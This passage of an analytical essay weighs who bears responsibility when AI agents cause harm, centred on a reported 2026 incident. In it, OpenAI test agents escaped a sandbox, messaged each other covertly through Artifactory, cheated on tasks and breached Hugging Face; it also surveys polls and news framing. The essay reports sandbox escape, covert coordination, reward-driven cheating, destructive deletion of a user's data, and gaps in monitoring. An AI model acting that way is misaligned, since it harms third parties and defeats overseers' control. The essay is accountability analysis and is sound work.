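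Those who favour the defect explanation reply that calling a product defective does blame someone. A defective design is one that somebody should have rejected for another, and the law commonly makes producers pay for harm from manufacturing defects even if they took every care. Brookings wants statutes to name the developer, deployer and operator, and to use the word "decide" only for people and institutions.

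Even when the companies involved are known, it is unclear which of them should pay. Anthropic supplied the model that deleted Crane's data, Cursor the tool, Railway the storage and PocketOS the token, and each could point to a fault in another company's part. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem with their view. If safety depended on the model alone, a company would be liable when its model failed to meet its guarantees. Because they think it does not, they call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy". Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of the model's share. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reported that Railway had restored his data within days and extended its 48-hour delay, and that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable announcement.

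## The case for looking first at the company's decisions

OpenAI's staff chose the test, built the sandbox, switched off some of the safeguards and restarted the runs on July 7. Supporters of the maker explanation want investigators to begin with decisions like these, because people made them and could have made them differently. Public Citizen, in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), stressed that the company had set the objectives and controlled the safeguards.

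Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this case at length in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They draw on their own report, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which describes the breach as an example of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They reject talk of misalignment because they think a model's outputs reflect no intent or knowledge of its own and are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans".

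That last step is hasty, because a guide dog's habits also result from human decisions, yet its trainer still explains its behavior by what it wants. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that step. An investigator can start with the company's decisions without settling whether the agents had aims.

### Rogue AI as an alibi

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, grants that "rogue" may describe an alarming event but objects that the word doesn't explain how the system got the power to do harm. In the PocketOS case, which he discusses, people had supplied that power through the token the agent found.

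Nguyen and colleagues worry that an official investigator who begins by asking why a model behaved as it did will soon end up in a technical argument on which the company is the leading expert. The event then starts to look new and unforeseeable, and it is harder to fault a company for something it could not have foreseen. They argue that investigators therefore risk building the company's defence for it.

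OpenAI's wording gives them some support. A spokesperson called the breach "unprecedented" in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But the report also concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, which makes it harder to read as an excuse.

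We also have more published evidence about what the agents did than about what the managers did. METR studied the agents' behaviour in detail but, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI investigated. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI to learn what staff knew and when.

Officials are investigating the company, even if the word "rogue" gives it an excuse. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several state attorneys general, including California's, have opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues complain that the public language around these inquiries often slips into talk of rogue agents.

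### From May 26 to July 29

Nguyen and colleagues used OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct the 64 days between the first warning and the last shutdown. OpenAI's technical report confirms their dates, but not all of their descriptions.

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. Nguyen and colleagues write that the team took no action to shut anything down. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did.

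On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as both a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Nguyen and colleagues describe the alert as "overridden", but according to OpenAI, staff investigated it and misjudged its importance.

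On July 5, after the agents' heavy traffic had knocked Artifactory out, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. Engineers patched this compromise before the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI adds that the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed. Nguyen and colleagues leave this out, although it arguably helps their case, because OpenAI's responders had identified the board more than a week earlier and the company failed to pass that information to the people who needed it.

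The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Nguyen and colleagues list three late steps after the next alert, on July 19: OpenAI shut down the research models by July 23, stopped all training and use of the main one on July 25, and found a last copy from the same family still running on July 29. They do not mention that responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after that alert and had completely blocked the test by July 20. The test behind the attack therefore ended about 54 days after the first warning. OpenAI spent the other ten days shutting down related models elsewhere.

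The earlier delay looks worse than it does in the 64-day sequence because, according to OpenAI's report, the research model that led the attack was trained while the message board was running and Artifactory offered a way onto the internet. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to talk to each other, and thinks this probably made it easier for them to think of using Artifactory. If so, the company's inaction in May and June may have helped teach the model to do what it did in July.

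OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the agents. It already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning, but management chose to use them mainly when staff used models for coding, and much less in research runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the current system benefits from hindsight and the old one might have done worse.

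### "What do we do about the tool?"

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, holds a blunt version of this view. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also described human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable if the tests lead to hacks. Five days after the event, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*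 (2026).

Ferguson has also opposed action against an AI developer. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. His two positions are consistent if responsibility lies with the person who gives the instruction. Rytr's customers would have asked for the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI's own staff set its agents to work.

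His comparison doesn't quite fit the breach, though, because an ordinary tool does what someone tells it to do, while OpenAI told its agents to exploit one specified weakness and they attacked another company. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, whose Senate testimony Zweifel-Keegan describes, agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but pointed out that US hacking law requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally.

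### Blaming the wrong human

People who agree that a human is responsible can still blame the wrong person. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

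One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, put the plane into a stall. Much of the coverage focused on their errors. Elish argued that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

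At OpenAI, the obvious candidates for this role are the on-call staff who advised on June 27 that the test could continue. They had more control than Elish's pilots, since they could have recommended stopping it. But they had not chosen to give many workloads the same Artifactory password, and they may not have had a quick way to stop the runs. Since the breach, OpenAI has been building tools to halt tests across the company, and it has promised to clarify who may pause or end a test. An inquiry that examined only the June 27 advice would miss the managers who had not provided those tools or made that authority clear before the breach.

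Companies can also push responsibility onto their customers. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of Character.ai, a companion app that reminds users the AI is not a real person. The article calls such warnings "not necessarily insensible", but asks why teenagers can freely use an app misleading enough to need them.

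### What people can learn from misplaced blame

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that people's complaints about a machine can show where the organisation around it failed. Killoran and Park therefore think that ignoring people who blame the machine would waste useful evidence, even if such blame lets executives off. They agree that an AI system cannot itself be responsible, because it lacks moral understanding and cannot make amends.

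They sort these complaints into three kinds. People who say they have no idea how a system works may be pointing to a design that its makers failed to explain. Complaints that the system ignored people, or that they couldn't change its decision, suggest that an organisation gave it too much authority. Condemnation, such as "it should never allow that to happen", indicates that the system crossed a moral line, which Killoran and Park think a technical repair alone is not enough to address.

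They open with a 2023 lawsuit in which families of deceased patients allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved. The families say the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the algorithm only as a guide. A court that looked only for a human decision might therefore stop at the reviewers and never consider the people who chose the tool.

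Killoran and Park propose the classification in an opinion article, and do not test whether a type of complaint reliably matches a type of failure. It does guard against ending an inquiry too early. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* also argues against looking for a "single culprit", and recommends tracing the whole story of a failure and dividing responsibility among teams. But when responsibility is divided, everyone may get a small share and nobody may change anything. Killoran and Park try to avoid this by asking who made which decisions and what duties they had at the time.

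### Could OpenAI have predicted it?

The maker explanation is less convincing if competent staff could not have predicted the harm. Under the Path Model, people blame a party for unintended harm only if they think the party should have prevented it and could have.

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the incident depends on how precise the prediction had to be. Nobody there could reasonably have guessed that agents would write messages in the names of folders. But by June 27 staff knew that agents in this test were exchanging messages and using Artifactory to move into the network, and they could easily have expected more of the same. OpenAI had also considered in general terms what such models might do. According to Fortune, the "critical" level in its risk policy covers models that can find previously unknown security flaws. Covino and colleagues cite media reports that OpenAI had been warned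 that its approach to training could lead to incidents like this one.

The case is weaker for the period before May 26. Agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20 and first posted a request for help on May 12, but OpenAI says it discovered these events in its later investigation. For those weeks, critics have to argue that the sandbox was badly designed from the start. OpenAI replies that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Hindsight also affects judgments of the June alert, because the staff who handled it did not know it would turn out to be the important one.

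Porcaro (2026) offers a way round the problem in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. American law treats some activities, such as blasting with explosives, as so dangerous that whoever carries them out must generally pay for the resulting damage, however careful they were. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this group because nobody can remove all of its risk. This comparison fits the breach better than Ferguson's tool does, because a contractor whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if nobody directed the blast at the wall.

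Porcaro settles who should pay by dropping the question of who decided badly. Saying that the bad decision was to build the system at all would treat a careful company exactly like a careless one, because the same could be said of every harm an AI system does.

### Why the agents did it

Even if an inquiry proved everything that Nguyen and colleagues allege, it would explain why nobody stopped the agents in time, but not why the agents did something that needed stopping. If they had given up on impossible tasks, the laboratory would have had no breach, even with the same poor supervision.

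Defenders of the maker explanation can rightly reply that the agents' behaviour was also the company's doing, since OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent and its training rewarded some successful cheating. But OpenAI did not choose to train agents that cheat. It says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but cannot easily ensure, at its scale, that every problem has an honest solution. Preventing a repeat requires finding out what the training taught the model, by studying its behaviour as well as the managers' decisions.

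Another reply is that investigators don't need to understand the agents to require a company to control them. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that these agents "could not be controlled". OpenAI did shut them down once it decided to, but the claim is less true of milder measures, since the July repair of Artifactory kept the agents off the internet for less than two days.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, combine the two explanations. They call the companies' testing procedures dangerously inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm, and they want the law to regulate how companies develop AI. But they trace the main danger to the unsolved problem of getting models to do what people intend. If they are right, even a well-managed company could not fully direct its models. Its managers would still have to decide whether to run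 them, and to decide responsibly, they would have to consider what the models were likely to do.

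## What surveys show people believe about AI and whom they hold responsible

Surveys show that most Americans worry about AI, but reveal much less about how people explain the harm it does. Pollsters usually ask how concerned people are rather than whether they think an AI system has aims of its own. A few surveys ask who should be held responsible for harm. No pollster seems to have published a question about who was to blame for the July 2026 breach.

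### Fear of AI and belief in its aims

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some of them may expect AI to turn against people, but others could have given the same answer because they expect a terrorist to build a weapon with AI or a faulty system to launch one by mistake.

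Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The second answer is close to the agent explanation, but "autonomous" may mean only that a system acts without supervision. For example, a driverless car that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect is autonomous, but it has no aim of hitting anyone.

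CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's lower figure of 33% doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because Quinnipiac made people choose the greater of two concerns. The 33% leaves out anyone who feared both dangers but chose the other.

The results also depend on how strong a claim people are asked to accept. From March 31 to April 2, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3 in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. People can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely, but the three polls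 also sampled different groups in different months, so wording may not explain the whole gap between 73% and 27%.

Questions about general mood are even further from the question of aims, because an illustrator who has lost work to AI and a person who expects a machine uprising could give identical answers. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in each, although many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll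 in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled, as Chalfant (2026) reported in September in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found Americans more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and online disinformation than people in most of the 32 countries it surveyed. These figures don't show whether people outside the United States are more or less likely than Americans to think that AI has aims, or whom they would hold responsible for harm.

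### Do people think AI has a mind?

In YouGov's spring survey, 7% of respondents said that some AI systems had already developed consciousness, 33% thought some probably or definitely would eventually, 33% thought they probably or definitely wouldn't, and 27% were not sure. Someone who answered "definitely won't happen" could still think that OpenAI's agents were pursuing a passing score.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey came closer to asking about aims. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how far they agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed at least somewhat, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who disagreed may have thought that AI can set its own aims, or may just have seen a chatbot make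 a mistake that nobody asked for.

Only 22% of the same people agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 20% that it can tell right from wrong. Before asking for their views, the survey described some AI technologies as able to work without human supervision, and generative AI as a "tool". Either description could have influenced the answers, and in opposite directions.

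In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected more than 12,000 responses over 12 months and identified 20 common metaphors. By their measure, the metaphors became 34% more human-like over the year. This is good evidence that human-like descriptions of AI were spreading, but weaker evidence that people believed AI has a mind. Someone who calls AI a thief, for example, may be accusing the companies that trained it on other people's work.

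### The company, the user or the machine

YouGov also asked who should be legally responsible when someone uses an AI system to create harmful content. People could choose the company that created the system, the user who prompted it, both or neither. In each of the two cases, about half chose both.

| Type of content | Company only | User only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libelous or defamatory | 18% | 25% | 49% | 8% |
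| Encourages people to harm themselves | 23% | 19% | 51% | 8% |

In total, 67% of respondents wanted the company to bear at least some legal responsibility for defamation (answering "company only" or "both"), and 74% did for content that encourages self-harm. That is substantial support for holding companies liable even when a user asked for the harmful content. But respondents who chose "both" didn't have to decide how much each party should pay, as a court must, or accept a more expensive or more restricted product as a result.

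These questions also don't fit the July breach well. OpenAI both created the models and gave them their tasks, so "company" and "user" would have been the same answer. YouGov's questions describe a user who prompted the system to produce the content, but OpenAI had not asked the agents to do what they did.

YouGov did not offer the AI itself or the government as an answer. The Wisconsin survey did ask about the AI, and 65% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, while 11% disagreed.

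This result is surprising because only 20% of the same respondents thought that AI could tell right from wrong. Since 65% wanted to hold AI responsible, at least 45% must have wanted to do so without agreeing that it can tell right from wrong. Malle and colleagues argue that it is appropriate to blame something only if it can understand norms, but perhaps many people don't apply that condition to machines.

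Respondents may also not have meant blame, since "held responsible" could mean that someone should switch the system off or that its developer should pay. The statement also assumed that AI makes decisions, and people who would rather have blamed the company had no way to say so. The survey shows that many people will hold an AI responsible when asked about it alone, but none of these polls tested how many would choose the AI from a list that included the company, the user and the government. Experiments with invented cases can test this more directly.

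Open-ended questions avoid the problem of missing answer options. In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) described an AI incident and asked people how they felt about it. Many blamed Elon Musk personally. Blaming one person is the most specific form of the maker explanation, though most AI companies don't have an owner as famous as Musk.

Other survey answers are consistent with the view that AI's makers are to blame for harm, but don't show that respondents hold it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted the companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People who think the leaders are reckless would probably support such standards, but so would people who think the AI itself is dangerous.

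### How people reacted to the story of the breach

The closest evidence of public opinion on the breach itself comes from focus groups, which can show how people reason but not how many reason that way. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups with conservative and liberal men and women, in late July and in August. The researchers tested messages in favour of AI safety rules.

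In the first round, the researchers cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to try to persuade participants that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers told the story of the breach instead. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers that had sounded like conjecture now seemed real. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

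The participants' responses don't establish that people naturally see the breach as the act of a machine with aims, because the script may have prompted that view. Engagious summarises its story as a model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and engaging in deception, which is the agent explanation. The script also mentioned science fiction and Hollywood before participants did. A script about ignored alerts and a shared password might have reminded them of careless employers they had known.

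Sponsors can also influence results through the options they offer. The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 and found that a majority preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to an outright ban or no restrictions. The institute also usefully tested whether preferences changed with the wording, but a moderate policy still has an advantage when the alternatives are two extremes.

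### Did opinion change after July 2026?

Quinnipiac's polls offer the clearest comparison of opinion before and after the breach. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. TechSpot reported that the March poll sampled 1,397 adults, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. The breach may have changed what people feared from AI without changing this figure, because a question about daily life is a poor measure of alarm about escaped agents.

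Fear of extinction had also been steady before the breach. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 about AI ending the human race, 46% were concerned, almost the same as in spring 2026. The average now hides a political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. But a comparison with 2023 can't show whether liberals became more worried before or after July 2026.

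A Rutgers-led survey found a similar divide, as described in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. In summer 2026, 30% of adults were angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024. Overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, but only because Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. The break-in doesn't obviously explain why Republicans became more confident. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which is at least as plausible an explanation.

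Even a sharp rise in fear between June and September would be hard to attribute to the breach, because other news could also have caused it. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30, and Quinnipiac described its September poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". If most Americans were like the people in Engagious's groups, they still had not heard of the breach weeks after it became public. It could have influenced them indirectly, for example through politicians who had heard of it.

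A better test would question the same people shortly before and after an incident, and compare those who had heard about it with those who had not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came close to meeting the first condition. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again from June 16 to July 19, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Opposition to new data centers near their homes rose from 49% to 61%, so views on AI can change quickly without an incident involving rogue agents. The second round ended two days before OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

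## How the news describes AI harm, and whether the wording changes readers' judgments

Few people have seen an AI system do serious harm, so most of what they know about such cases probably comes from the news. In a news report, "The models hacked a company" suggests the agent explanation, while "OpenAI lost control of its models" suggests the maker explanation. News articles have more often described AI as something people use than as something that acts, but several headlines about the July breach said the models did the hacking. Critics worry that such wording draws blame away from companies. Two large experiments found little sign that describing AI in human-like terms is enough on its own to change readers' judgments, but neither used a story like the breach.

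### Cautionary stories

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the lessons that news stories convey. They collected 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 comparison articles on other subjects, all in English and published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two AI models summed up each article's moral in a sentence, then reduced it to two or three keywords. For example, a story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice might get the keywords "risk" and "responsibility".

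North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to have a cautionary moral. Much of this gap seems to come from North American news being more negative in general. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for whether each article was negative, neutral or positive, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They estimate that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8–14.7% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even more likely to be negative, at 40.8%. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because an article that warns about AI will usually sound negative for that reason.

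A reporter can warn readers about a chatbot that invents legal cases without suggesting that it meant to mislead anyone. The keywords that set North American coverage apart included "risk" and "bias", but also "greed" and "exploitation", which are accusations people usually make against companies. Some of these stories may therefore have blamed the AI's maker for the harm, though we can't tell from the keywords alone whom the stories accused.

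### AI as a tool and AI as an actor

Grammar is a more direct measure of who is acting. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analyzed 49,120 sentences about AI from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They used software to label AI's role in each sentence. For example, AI is an instrument in "the bank used AI to detect fraud" but the agent of an intentional act in "AI carried out the check".

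The software classified AI as an instrument 2,709 times and as the agent of an intentional act 385 times, or about seven to one. Relative to the other roles, neither became significantly more or less common after the launch. The ratio depends on which roles are included, since AI also appeared 522 times as a helper and 285 times as a creator. The software also skipped sentences that referred to AI only as "it", and so would have missed much of a story that named the system once and then described what "it" decided.

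Sentences that described AI as thinking or speaking fell from 3.22% of the total before the launch to 2.33% afterwards. The earlier share was higher partly because news sites ran many stories about image generators in 2022. Lines from these stories, such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50", made up more than a fifth of such sentences before the launch. Coverage of AI also grew so fast that the number of thinking and speaking sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. Someone who read only about AI would have seen this language less often, but an ordinary news reader would probably have seen it more.

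The news did come to portray AI as more dangerous. Two people read 400 sentences that mentioned some kind of danger, half from before the launch and half from after it. By one person's count, AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other person's figures were similar. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise partly to stories about people using AI to defraud or abuse others. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, and readers could apply any of the three explanations to them.

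In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) looked for language that credits AI with a human-like mind in 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets from 2022 to 2024. They found some, but it wasn't dominant, and it varied more between outlets than between regions, which suggests that editors' habits matter more than national culture. None of these studies covers articles published after 2024, so they can't show how journalists write about AI agents that break into companies.

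### Who is responsible in the stories

Researchers do not seem to have counted how often news reports attribute AI harm to a machine's aims, a faulty product or a company's decisions. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) comes fairly close by examining whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal held responsible for creating and for solving ethical problems with generative AI. Both newspapers placed responsibility at the level of society more often than on individuals. That comparison does not show how often they held the AI itself responsible.

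Other studies show which harms reporters write about. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles published in 27 countries. Risks to society were the most common of their six categories, followed by risks to people's legal rights. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. People who followed the news before the breach would therefore have read much more about AI's effects on society than about machines escaping human control.

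Journalists often have little information from the companies involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms. Of the 163 reports the database had labelled as responses to incidents, 97% did not count as an official response from the developer or deployer. Many of the reactions in these reports blamed a third party or the user. The July breach was unusual because OpenAI gave its own account within days, and many headlines began with what OpenAI had said.

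### Five headlines about the July breach

Five headlines from July 21 and 22 show how differently writers can describe the same event. They were chosen because they differ, so they can't show how common each wording was.

In three of the headlines, OpenAI makes an announcement and its models do the harm. The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, used "went rogue and hacked". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) used "broke out" and "hacked", which also make the models the actors but don't suggest rebellion. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, used "admits" instead of "says", which implies that OpenAI bore some responsibility. But "on their own" means that nobody ordered the attack, so the headline combines the agent explanation with a hint of the maker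 explanation.

Willison's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, attributes the attack to OpenAI. Under the Path Model, "OpenAI's" identifies the company as the cause and "accidental" means it intended no harm, so readers still have to judge whether it should have prevented the attack. But Willison's summary below the headline gives the agent explanation, saying that a model broke out of its sandbox "all so it could cheat on the test".

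The headline of Alspach (2026), *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, uses the noun "hack" with no subject, so it doesn't attribute the act to either the AI or its maker. The article itself describes models acting on "essentially their own volition", then reports an executive's alarm that a leading AI company could "lose control" of a model. Someone who read the whole article would have seen both the agent and the maker explanations.

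OpenAI's own title uses the term "security incident" and does not indicate who caused the breach. None of the five news and blog headlines mentioned a faulty sandbox, although OpenAI had reported one.

Critics of human-like language would rewrite several of these headlines. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* objects to an NBC News headline in which the chatbot Grok "issues apology" for antisemitic posts. An editor could easily fix this by writing that Grok produced an apology when a user asked for one. The breach is harder to reword, because a headline that made people the actors, such as "OpenAI staff used AI to hack Hugging Face", would be false. An editor could write that software OpenAI was testing gained access to Hugging Face's servers. This is accurate, but it omits that the software went beyond its instructions, which is much of what made the event news.

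Headlines like these therefore differ both in the information they give and in how human they make the AI sound. To test whether human-like wording matters by itself, researchers have to change the wording and keep the facts the same.

### An early test of trust

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between invented AI products. The products came in eight pairs, such as two drone systems or two tutoring apps. The researchers described one product in each pair, chosen at random, in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. They used four kinds of human-like language: words for thinking, acting independently, biology (such as "neurons") and conversation.

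When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times and the one with the plain description 2,441 times, a 51% to 49% split that could easily be chance. The result was much the same when they were asked which product would give its users better output.

The exceptions were recommendation systems and personal assistants, for which participants preferred human-like descriptions, and drones, for which they preferred plain descriptions in one of the two rounds. People aged 61 to 65 also favoured human-like wording. The researchers made many comparisons, so some of these results may be due to chance. In their comments, participants often explained their choices by what the product did. One trusted a system more because it dealt with hobbies and the other dealt with money.

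The result is more persuasive because two of the researchers, Inie and Emily Bender, are prominent critics of human-like language and might have expected the opposite. But participants had to pick one product from each pair, and some said they distrusted both. The experiment also measured trust in products before any harm had occurred, not whom people blame afterward.

### Matched texts and responsibility for harm

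Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, directly tested whether wording changes readers' judgments of responsibility. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and kept the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Most read three articles, totaling seven or eight pages, about either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers had taken real explainers from companies and magazines, shortened them, and edited them into two versions.

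The human-like version made AI the actor and used verbs that normally describe humans. The plain version described people using AI as a tool, or used more mechanical verbs. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants considered six short cases of harm. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, AI replacing doctors and teachers, safety testing, and AI's effect on society.

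Before the reading, people on average ranked the user first, the developer or deployer second and the AI last, though the gaps were modest. The invented cases may have favoured this order, because each involved a person who relied on the AI or misused it. In one, a student copies a wrong answer into his homework. In the Wisconsin survey, by contrast, most people were willing to hold AI responsible, but they had nobody else to choose.

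Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to assess whether the wording had an effect. A Bayes factor compares how likely the results are under two hypotheses, here that the wording had no effect and that it had some effect. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

This method can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, which an ordinary significance test cannot. Hou and colleagues treat a factor below 3 as inconclusive, from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence. The table gives the factors in favour of no effect for the four outcomes closest to blame.

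| Outcome | Both technologies together | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's responsibility | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Developer's or deployer's responsibility | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| User's responsibility | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |

The combined results for both technologies favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all four in the table. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues conclude that any immediate effect of human-like wording on public opinion is modest.

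The evidence is weaker for language models alone, which matter most here because OpenAI's agents ran on them. The results on the AI's responsibility and on loss of control were inconclusive. The evidence looks stronger when the technologies are combined, partly because small differences cancel out. People who read the human-like version about language models held the AI slightly more responsible than those who read the plain version, by about 0.06 of a rank. For recommendation systems, a similarly small difference went the other way. Both differences could be due to chance, but averaging them hides any effect for language models.

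The result on developers is more reassuring for anyone who fears that human-like language leads readers to blame companies less. Even for language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of 4.91. That figure depends on how large an effect the researchers thought plausible, and it fell to 2.60, which is inconclusive, when they repeated the calculation for effects half as large. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large shift in blame away from developers, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

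### A text about danger

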